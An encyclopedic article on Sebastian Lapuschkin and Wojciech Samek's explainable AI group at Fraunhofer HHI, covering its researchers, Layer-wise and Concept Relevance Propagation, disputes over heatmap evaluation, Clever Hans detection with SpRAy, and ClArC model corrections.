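# Sebastian Lapuschkin's explainable AI group at Fraunhofer HHI: its researchers and their work

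## The group, its people and relevance propagation

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, headed jointly by Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, develops methods that show how neural networks reach their outputs. A neural network stores what it learns from data in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading them. It can give correct answers for bad reasons, and its accuracy on test data may not reveal this. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to find the reasons behind a network's answers.

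The group is best known for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a method from 2015. LRP scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, for its contribution to one output. Researchers usually draw these scores over the image as a heatmap. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a statement from July 2025, divides the Berlin work into three periods. Until 2018 the work dealt with single predictions. Between 2018 and 2023 the researchers looked inside models for the concepts the models had learned, using tools such as Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). Since then they have tried to describe whole models unit by unit, as in the SemanticLens system.

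### The institute and its neighbours

HHI belongs to Fraunhofer, Germany's organisation for applied research, and its full name is still the Fraunhofer Institute for Telecommunications. In a press release carried by the science news service idw, its director, Thomas Wiegand, named its core areas as video and AI, communication and networks, and photonics. Wiegand has also co-authored several of the XAI group's papers. The group is part of the AI department, which Samek also heads. In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI's team page listed 26 people below the two heads.

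Much of the group's work is done jointly by HHI and the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). Samek received a doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014 and has held its chair of Machine Learning and Communications since 1 May 2022. Samek is also a fellow of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), a research institute at the university, according to the BIFOLD profile *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. Klaus-Robert Müller co-directs BIFOLD and leads TU Berlin's machine learning group. Müller co-wrote the 2015 paper on LRP, and Fraunhofer HHI's publication list for Lapuschkin includes at least one joint paper with Müller for every year from 2015 to 2023. The institutions' doctoral training also overlaps. Leila Arras, whose research extended LRP to networks that process text and other sequences, is on HHI's staff and belongs to the BIFOLD Graduate School, according to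 the BIFOLD profile *Leila Arras*.

LRP is hard to credit to one institution. HHI's 2025 statement attributes it to a team under Müller and Samek, while Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Topics* attributes it to the XAI group "together with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo". The 2015 paper lists addresses at HHI, TU Berlin, the Charité hospital, Korea University and a university in Singapore, but none in Oslo. Its first author appears as Sebastian Bach, the name Lapuschkin published under until 2016, so anyone tracing the early work needs both names.

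### Five researchers

Five younger researchers appear throughout the group's later work, including Reduan Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer. Achtibat is first author of the 2023 paper on concept relevance propagation (CRP), which splits a heatmap into one heatmap per concept. Dreyer co-wrote that paper and later led SemanticLens. Dreyer's dissertation combines these methods into a framework for searching, labelling and auditing the units of a vision model.

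Frederik Pahde works on repairing models that have learned to rely on irrelevant features. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and Lapuschkin, 2025) deals with medical models and the data that led them to rely on such features. Leander Weber has worked on how to test explanations and how to use them to improve a model during or after training.

Christopher Anders studied how to find and remove biases that a network has learned without retraining it from scratch, and led the development of Zennit, a software package that computes LRP. TU Berlin's *Dr. Christopher J. Anders* lists Anders as a research associate at BIFOLD and doctoral researcher in Müller's group from November 2018 to June 2024. Anders was never an HHI employee. Anders successfully defended the thesis, "Debugging Learning Algorithms", in early 2024, according to BIFOLD's interview with Anders, *How to remove biases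 from neural networks*. In July 2024 Anders joined RIKEN AIP, a research centre in Tokyo.

The other four were still at HHI in March 2026, and the team page listed none of them with a doctoral title. TU Berlin has published Dreyer's dissertation, which German universities normally do only after the defence. Achtibat, Pahde and Weber were probably still working towards their doctorates, though the team page may have been out of date.

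The group also has smaller lines of work on tracing outputs back to training examples, on networks that solve physical equations, and on diffusion models, which generate images from noise.

### How relevance propagation works

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which it passes to the layer above. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In an image classifier, the lowest layer holds the pixels and the highest holds one score for each possible class.

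LRP runs after the network has produced its scores. It takes the score for one class, treats it as the relevance of the neuron at the top and shares it out downwards, layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, share it in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum. If neuron *k* has relevance *R*ₖ, and neuron *i* below it has activation *a*ᵢ and connects to it with weight *w*ᵢₖ, then *i* receives from *k* the message

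$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1 to its sum. The inputs supplied three quarters and one quarter of the sum, so the neuron passes back relevance of 6 and 2. Each neuron in the lower layer adds up the relevance it receives from above, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels. Because every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, the relevance in each layer adds up to the original score. Bach and colleagues compare this to a conservation law. Pixels with positive relevance are evidence for the class, and those with negative relevance are evidence against it.

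When some contributions are negative, one input's share of the relevance can exceed the total. If the two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the sum is 2, and the neuron passes back its relevance of 8 as 12 and −4. The shares grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling out, and at a sum of zero the rule would require dividing by zero. Bach and colleagues pointed this out themselves. Practitioners now use variants of the rule. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, which limits extreme shares but loses a little relevance. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. The "flat" rule ignores the weights in the lowest layer and spreads relevance evenly over the image patch that a neuron covers. Binder, Weber and colleagues combined four rules in a single network in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). LRP is therefore a family of methods, and two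 LRP heatmaps of the same prediction can look quite different.

Conservation alone does not make a heatmap meaningful, as a counterexample in the 2015 paper shows. In it, a classifier adds two contributions, 5 and −2, for a score of 3. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives about 2.1 and 0.9. These add up to 3, but the second input now appears to support the score it lowered. Relevances of 5 and −2 also add up to 3, and they have the right signs. Bach and colleagues accordingly defined LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. Choosing among those algorithms requires some other justification, and much of the later testing is an attempt to provide one.

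### Was it the first?

HHI calls LRP "the first general method for systematically explaining neural decisions". BIFOLD, announcing the same statement on its own site, wrote "one of the first". BIFOLD's wording is better supported, because the 2015 paper discusses earlier techniques. One is sensitivity maps, which colour each pixel by the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another works back, one layer at a time, through a convolutional network, the standard kind for images.

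LRP divides up the score the network gave, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small change in the input. A black pixel with value zero, for example, may have a steep gradient although it added nothing to the score. Bach and colleagues also objected that the gradient need not point towards the nearest input on which the classifier would be undecided, which was the comparison they cared about. Their method was unusually general for its time, covering both neural networks and the older "bag of words" classifiers, which describe an image by counting small local patterns. Two years later, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) applied it to text in *What is relevant in a text document?*, giving each word a score for or against a topic.

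Still, LRP is closer to gradients than the contrast suggests. In a network of ReLU neurons with no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's sum), the basic LRP rule gives each pixel a relevance equal to its gradient multiplied by its value. This is because dividing every neuron's relevance by its activation turns the rule above into the chain rule for gradients. In practice, LRP heatmaps differ mostly because of the later variants.

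### Judging a heatmap without knowing the answer

People use heatmaps because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on. A heatmap that looks sensible may simply match what the viewer expected, so researchers test whether the effects that would follow from a correct heatmap occur.

Pixel flipping is the most direct such test. It ranks the pixels by relevance, destroys the highest-ranked ones first and tracks the score. If the heatmap is faithful to the model, the score falls quickly. But the score may also fall because an image with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data. Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with patches from a blurred copy to keep the images more natural. The filling can change which method performs best, and Johanna Vielhaben of the HHI group studied that problem with Stefan Blücher and Nils Strodthoff in a 2024 paper, which Fraunhofer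 HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists among the group's publications.

Another way to test a heatmap is to check whether the relevance falls on the object in the image. This assumes that the network relies on the object. In HHI's best-known example, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, so an accurate heatmap would fail the test. Arras, Ahmed Osman and Samek tried to avoid this problem with CLEVR-XAI (2022), a set of artificial scenes in which the designers control what a correct answer depends on. This gives a firmer standard, but only for artificial scenes.

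With so many tests in circulation, authors could pick the ones that suited their method. Anna Hedström, Weber and six colleagues, Lapuschkin and Samek among them, responded in 2023 with Quantus, a software toolkit that puts the tests in one place and sorts them into six groups:

- Faithfulness tests, such as pixel flipping, compare relevance with the effect of changing the input.
- Robustness tests measure how far a heatmap shifts when the input barely changes.
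- Localisation tests look for relevance on the object.
- Complexity tests reward maps with few important pixels.
- Randomisation tests scramble the model and expect the heatmap to change.
- Axiomatic tests check formal properties, for instance whether the scores add up to the output.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, uses the same six groups and still describes inconsistent evaluation as a key gap in the field. A common toolkit makes results easier to compare, but it does not show which test deserves the most weight. Researchers argued at length over how much weight to give the randomisation tests.

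### The dispute over sanity checks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomisation test in 2018 as a "sanity check". It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. If they still look alike, the explanation method apparently doesn't depend on what the network learned and should be discarded. The reasoning is attractive, and both LRP and Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did badly on the test.

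Binder and colleagues noticed that pixel flipping gave the opposite ranking to the sanity check. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one). Those three had done best in the sanity check, so the two kinds of test were unlikely to both be good measures of quality.

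Part of the explanation lies in how the check compares heatmaps. It uses a similarity index called SSIM, and one factor in that index, for two corresponding patches A and B, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, the other σ terms are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. If the patches have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero and almost nothing remains in the numerator. So a method that paints random noise, and explains nothing at all, gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which helps them here for the wrong reason.

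The other part concerns the scrambling, which randomises the upper layers and leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not react to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot react to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap must leave the grass blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16, a standard image network, by keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. Lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face kept their relevance. In ResNet-34, a network whose "skip connections" carry signals around layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores, so the model had changed less than the test assumes.

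Five of the six people who wrote this critique also co-wrote the 2015 LRP paper, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their point about noise follows from the formula, so it does not depend on trusting them. Their argument about the lower layers is also sound, but it shows only that some similarity should remain, not how much is too much. It could therefore be used to defend a method that really did ignore the upper layers. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but they object to using this one test to rank or reject methods.

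Hedström, Weber, Lapuschkin and Marina Höhne proposed two revised versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages heatmaps over many slightly disturbed copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise cancels out and is no longer mistaken for sensitivity. The other doesn't use the similarity index. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes. A heatmap that was mostly noise to begin with can't become much more disordered, so it no longer passes easily.

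### Compactness

A heatmap can be faithful and still be a scatter of dots that no one can interpret. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, tried to put a number on this. Their method keeps the 20% of pixels with the strongest scores, positive or negative, and connects them with the shortest possible network of lines, a minimum spanning tree. Compactness is then

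$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L}$$

where *A* is the area of the smallest convex outline around the pixels, |*V*| is their number and *L* is the total length of the tree. A few dense clusters close together score high.

The team, which included Weber, Lapuschkin and Samek, ran it on 250 photographs with three networks. The third network, SimCLR, was trained on unlabeled images. The table gives mean scores after scaling.

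| Attribution method | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 265.0 | 197.8 | not applied |
| LRP with the flat rule | 144.7 | 140.0 | 135.5 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 131.0 | 135.2 | 129.5 |
| LRP-ε | 131.3 | 119.1 | 120.1 |
| SHAP | 116.3 | 118.0 | 122.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 116.0 | 118.2 | 119.2 |

GradCAM wins easily because it computes a very coarse map, typically 7 by 7 cells, from a late layer and enlarges it. SHAP, which uses a formula for fair shares from game theory, is almost level with integrated gradients. The LRP variants fall in between, and LRP-ε does better on ResNet-34 partly because of an artefact of that network's shortcut connections.

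The measure picks up differences that older ones miss. Two heatmaps with nearly identical values on an existing complexity measure (50,172 and 50,176) look different to the eye and scored 160.6 and 124.9 for compactness. But Mesgari and colleagues found no consistent correlation between compactness and either faithfulness or localisation, so a compact heatmap may well be wrong. Blob-like heatmaps also tend to score highly. When they coarsened LRP maps step by step, the score peaked at 307.7 with the flat rule in the ten lowest layers, although they thought the map with the flat rule in about one layer looked best. They present the score as reflecting which heatmaps people find legible, but they have not yet tested this with people.

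## Finding and removing faulty decision rules, 2019 to 2026

A heatmap explains a single prediction, so finding out whether a model follows a bad rule throughout a dataset requires comparing many heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to do this. The group was looking for models that give right answers by relying on an artefact, a feature of the data that has nothing to do with the task. They called these models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its examiner's body language.

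### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Their best-known example compares two image classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that turns local patterns in an image into statistics and feeds them to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

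The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

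### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Finding the tag this way depends on somebody looking at the right heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates part of the search by sorting the heatmaps into groups. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to one small size and links each to those most similar to it. The result is a graph, which a matrix *S* describes by listing the similarity of every linked pair. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, then uses the eigenvalues of a second matrix,

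$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the graph consisted of four entirely separate pieces, exactly four eigenvalues of *L* would be zero. In real data they are only close to zero, so a jump after the fourth smallest eigenvalue suggests four clusters. A person then looks at the clusters and decides what they have in common.

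SpRAy found four clusters for the horse images. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two it lay on the copyright tag, with one cluster for portrait-format pictures and one for landscape-format pictures.

SpRAy also found a problem in the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they checked the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

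Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, scaled the method to ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. That was too many to inspect their eigenvalues one by one, so they scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into clusters and examined the highest-scoring classes first. They found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, and mannequin heads that counted as evidence for "stole", a kind of shawl.

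Anders and colleagues also tested a simpler existing technique, which looks for outliers in a network's activations and needs no heatmaps. It works perfectly when an attacker puts a small grey patch on images of other things and relabels them "airplane". But when the researchers put the same patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, the technique did no better than chance. An aeroplane with a patch still looks like an aeroplane, so its activations do not stand out.

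A person still has to check the clusters SpRAy finds. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed the artefact, bare male torsos. Anders and colleagues also found artefacts in some of the lowest-ranked classes, so a low score does not rule them out.

### Does relevance on a watermark mean reliance on it?

All of this assumes that relevance on a watermark reveals something about the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption, with the 2019 paper as their main target. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. The third version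 had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, to the networks, using test images with and without the watermark.

The networks trained on confounded data had clearly learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer correlated with the class. Yet their heatmaps barely differed from those of the other networks. In all three settings, the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution of the image. For LRP-ε, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained 3%. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

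Part of the disagreement is about what a heatmap should show. LRP was meant to show which inputs contributed to the model's output, while Clark, Wilming and colleagues want to know which inputs are informative about the correct answer. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, *x*₁ = *y* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *y* is the quantity to predict and *d* is noise. The perfect model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂. It uses *x*₂ to cancel the noise, although *x*₂ alone carries no information about *y*. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. A heatmap that highlights *x*₂ correctly shows that the model uses it, but anyone who mistakes *x*₂ for a shortcut and removes it will make the model worse.

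The AUROC of networks that had never seen a watermark in training fell from 89.8% on clean images to 87.1% when half the images of each class had the watermark. The watermark therefore affected their output, so assigning it some relevance was justified. This justification is weaker for the networks trained on balanced data, because they did almost equally well with and without watermarks, yet their heatmaps still highlighted the watermark. They may have been using those pixels to cancel the watermark out, as in the example, but the experiment cannot show whether they were.

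The most damaging result for LRP-ε came when Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed much as before, but LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without the watermark, even in networks that relied on the watermark. This fits the basic LRP rule, which, like gradient times input, gives little relevance to pixels with values near zero, whatever their role. Another variant, LRP-αβ, did not show this reversal.

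The group does not seem to have published a reply, but its earlier work contains parts of one. Besides using heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse finding by removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere, which changed the classifier's predictions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). They switched off the 20 most relevant filters responding to a watermark on pictures of safes, and found that the watermark had helped the network but was not decisive.

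There is also some evidence that SpRAy's clusters depend on more than what stands out in a picture. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, one for each digit, with 20% of that digit's images in a distinctive colour. The coloured images formed their own cluster for only six digits, though they should have done so for all ten if salience were all that mattered. In five of those six cases the network had learned the colour as a shortcut, since its accuracy fell from 98–99% on normal test digits to below 30% when every test digit had that colour. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, and no separate cluster appeared. The match was imperfect, since colour severely disrupted the network for 8, yet no cluster was visible. Each digit also had a different colour, which may have affected the result.

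Relevance on a watermark is a reason to test a model, but it does not by itself show that the model is a Clever Hans predictor, and a heatmap without it does not rule this out. Changing the suspected artefact and checking whether the output changes gives more convincing evidence. This test is easy once someone has identified a possible artefact, and SpRAy is still useful for finding possible artefacts.

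### Removing the artefact

Once researchers have found an artefact, they could delete the affected images and retrain the model, but this wastes data and may be expensive. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact to images of every class and continues training the model. If images of cats, cars and horses all have the copyright tag, the tag no longer helps to tell them apart, so the model has to use something else. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artefact inside the network and, in its basic form, needs no further training.

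Both can work on the activations of a chosen layer. Each image produces a list of activations there, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept activation vector (CAV), an idea that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction in this space that stands for a concept. The usual way to find one is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, and take its weights. If *v* is the artefact's CAV, scaled to length 1, ClArC replaces the activations *a* with

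$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

This sets the component along *v* to that of a reference point *z* and leaves every other direction unchanged. In P-ClArC, *z* is the average of the clean images, so the later layers process every image as if it were clean. In A-ClArC, *z* is the average of the images with the artefact, and the later layers are then retrained.

P-ClArC therefore depends on an accurate *v*. It also assumes that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to *v*, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

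### When the best separator is the wrong direction

Researchers usually find *v* by training a linear classifier, which gives the direction that best separates two sets of images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues showed in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022, published at ICLR in 2025) that this method is flawed, because that direction can differ from the one in which the artefact moves the activations.

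Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the artefact raises the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, shifting the activations by (2, 0). Both neurons also pick up the same noise *d*, perhaps from the lighting, so an image has activations (*d*, *d*) without the artefact and (2 + *d*, *d*) with it. If the noise is large, the first neuron alone cannot separate the images well. But subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's always gives 0 without the artefact and 2 with it. The best separator is therefore (1, −1), although the artefact lies along (1, 0).

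When P-ClArC removes the direction (1, −1) from the artefact's shift of (2, 0), it subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1). Half of the artefact's effect on the first neuron remains, and the artefact now also affects the second neuron. The later layers can still respond to both effects. Removing the direction (1, 0) instead takes away the whole shift.

Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern-based CAVs, which measure how the activations vary with the artefact:

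$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

Here *q* is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others. In the example, the noise is unrelated to *q* and drops out, leaving the correct direction, (2, 0). The second neuron has the same role as the suppressor *x*₂ in Clark and Wilming's example. The formula also has the same form as the "activation pattern" that Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for interpreting linear models, and Haufe is a co-author of the watermark study. The repair to ClArC and the criticism of heatmaps thus both start from the observation that a model's weights also respond to things unrelated to what it is predicting.

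### Protecting useful features

P-ClArC can remove useful information even when the direction is right. If the first neuron in the example also responds to horses' legs, P-ClArC erases that information too, for every image, with or without the artefact. A feature that misleads the model about one class may also be legitimate evidence for another.

Dreyer and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2024 with Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which leaves the activations alone and retrains the model with a penalty. The penalty is

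$$\left(\nabla_a\left[m \cdot f(a)\right] \cdot v\right)^2$$

where *f*(*a*) is the list of class scores and *m* gives each class a weight. The penalty is large if moving the activations along the artefact's direction changes the scores. Setting a class's weight in *m* to zero exempts that class. Dreyer and colleagues found that this usually corrected models better than A-ClArC or P-ClArC.

Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues proposed an alternative the same year, called reactive correction. It suppresses the artefact only when a condition holds, for instance when the model predicts the class that the artefact affects. This preserves useful features in the other images, but the result depends on choosing the condition well.

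These corrections are one stage in Reveal to Revise, a cycle that Pahde and colleagues proposed in 2023 and applied to medical images. Researchers look for a suspicious feature, locate it in the data, correct the model and test how sensitive it still is to the feature. They can repeat the cycle, because a model may start relying on another shortcut once the first is removed.

In 2023, Weber and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Feedback Propagation, which uses relevance to train networks from the start. It assigns a reward to the network's output and passes that reward back through the layers, much as LRP passes back relevance. The method strengthens connections that contributed to good outputs and weakens the others. Because it needs no gradients, it can also train networks whose neurons only switch on or off, where ordinary training has no useful gradient.

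### Comparing the corrections

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five sources of images:

- Squares: artificial images in which the network should judge the brightness of a small square, and the background brightness is the artefact.
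- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with a more or less opaque watermark as the artefact.
- Blond: photographs of celebrities, with the person's gender as the artefact.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples that may contain cancer, with a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the artefact.

Every dataset except Follicles, which kept its natural imbalance, came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the artefact matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, it was evenly spread in one class and strongly skewed in the other. The rarest combinations of class and artefact had eight training images and two validation images.

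Two of the corrections, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, do not use explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) use explanations. CFKD changes an image just enough to flip the model's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

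The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four combinations of class and artefact. All methods except CFKD had the true artefact labels. The last row is the plain average of the nine results.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
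| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
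| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. P-ClArC gained less than RR-ClArC on average, but it was the only one of the three that improved the model every time. It also needed the least retraining, at most 25 rounds, whereas RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200.

Bender led the development of CFKD, and Delzer has co-written a paper on it. Both work in TU Berlin's machine learning group, the Fraunhofer group's long-standing partner, so this is not an independent test. They do not seem to have favoured CFKD in the tuning, since they searched extensively for good ClArC settings and ran CFKD mostly on its defaults. But CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, who would have to judge thousands of altered images. DFR was at a disadvantage because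 it works best with images the model has not trained on. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused training images that the model had usually learned almost perfectly.

The rarest groups had only two validation images, so choosing the best settings was also partly luck. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC used an ordinary CAV and reached 76.6%, but it would have reached 81.1% with a pattern-based CAV.

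In practice nobody has the true artefact labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. These were almost perfect on Squares but unusable on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand. Sometimes SpRAy sorted the images by something other than the intended artefact, such as a black bar on some tissue samples or the background colour of portraits. These may have been real, unplanned artefacts, which SpRAy is supposed to find, but they didn't help correct the intended one. Poor labels can also make a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels reached 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected model.

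## From heatmaps to concepts, 2022 to 2024

A person has to interpret the clusters SpRAy produces, because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) illustrates this with a network that estimates age from portraits. In three portraits the relevance is on the eyes, but the network had responded to large irises in a child, the visible whites of the eyes in a young adult, and wrinkles in a person it estimated to be over 60.

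People looking at heatmaps fill this gap with their own knowledge. That often works for photographs, but Fraunhofer HHI's *Human Understandable Explanations* argues that heatmaps are uninformative to viewers who lack expertise in the data. In BIFOLD's *AI - finally explainable to humans*, Lapuschkin says the new method moves the explanation from the pixels into the "concept space" of the network's higher layers.

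### One heatmap per concept

Neurons in the higher layers often respond to something people can recognise, such as fur or eyes. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) uses this to split a heatmap. It starts like LRP, passing relevance down from the score for one class. At a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every neuron to zero, except for those under study, and lets the rest flow on to the pixels. This adds one factor to the LRP rule:

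$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \delta_k \cdot R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here δₖ is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the others. In layers where the user chooses none, δₖ is 1 for every neuron.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 8, and a hidden layer has a fur neuron with relevance 6 and an eye neuron with relevance 2. Pixel 1 supplied two thirds of the fur neuron's sum and pixel 2 the remaining third. Pixels 2 and 3 each supplied half of the eye neuron's sum. Masking one neuron at a time gives two heatmaps, which add up to the LRP heatmap:

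| Heatmap | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, fur neuron only | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| CRP, eye neuron only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The LRP heatmap doesn't show that pixel 2 matters for two reasons. The totals show that fur contributed three times as much as eyes. Since CRP only divides up an LRP heatmap, it inherits any faults of the LRP variant used.

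In image networks, the unit of study is usually a channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. CRP ranks the channels by relevance and the user looks at the top few, so nobody has to label concepts beforehand. Users can also trace a channel's relevance to channels in lower layers. When Achtibat and colleagues did this for a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

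### Choosing reference images

A CRP heatmap only marks a region, so users also need examples of what a channel responds to. Researchers traditionally collect the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, and crop them to the part that the channel's heatmap highlights. They call this Relevance Maximization.

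The two sets can differ because a neuron's activation depends only on the layers below it, while its relevance also depends on the layers above. Suppose a stripe neuron has an activation of 10 on a picture of a fence, but the layers above don't use it for the predicted class. On a picture of a zebra, its activation is only 4, but it contributes most of the score. The fence ranks higher by activation, and the zebra ranks higher by relevance.

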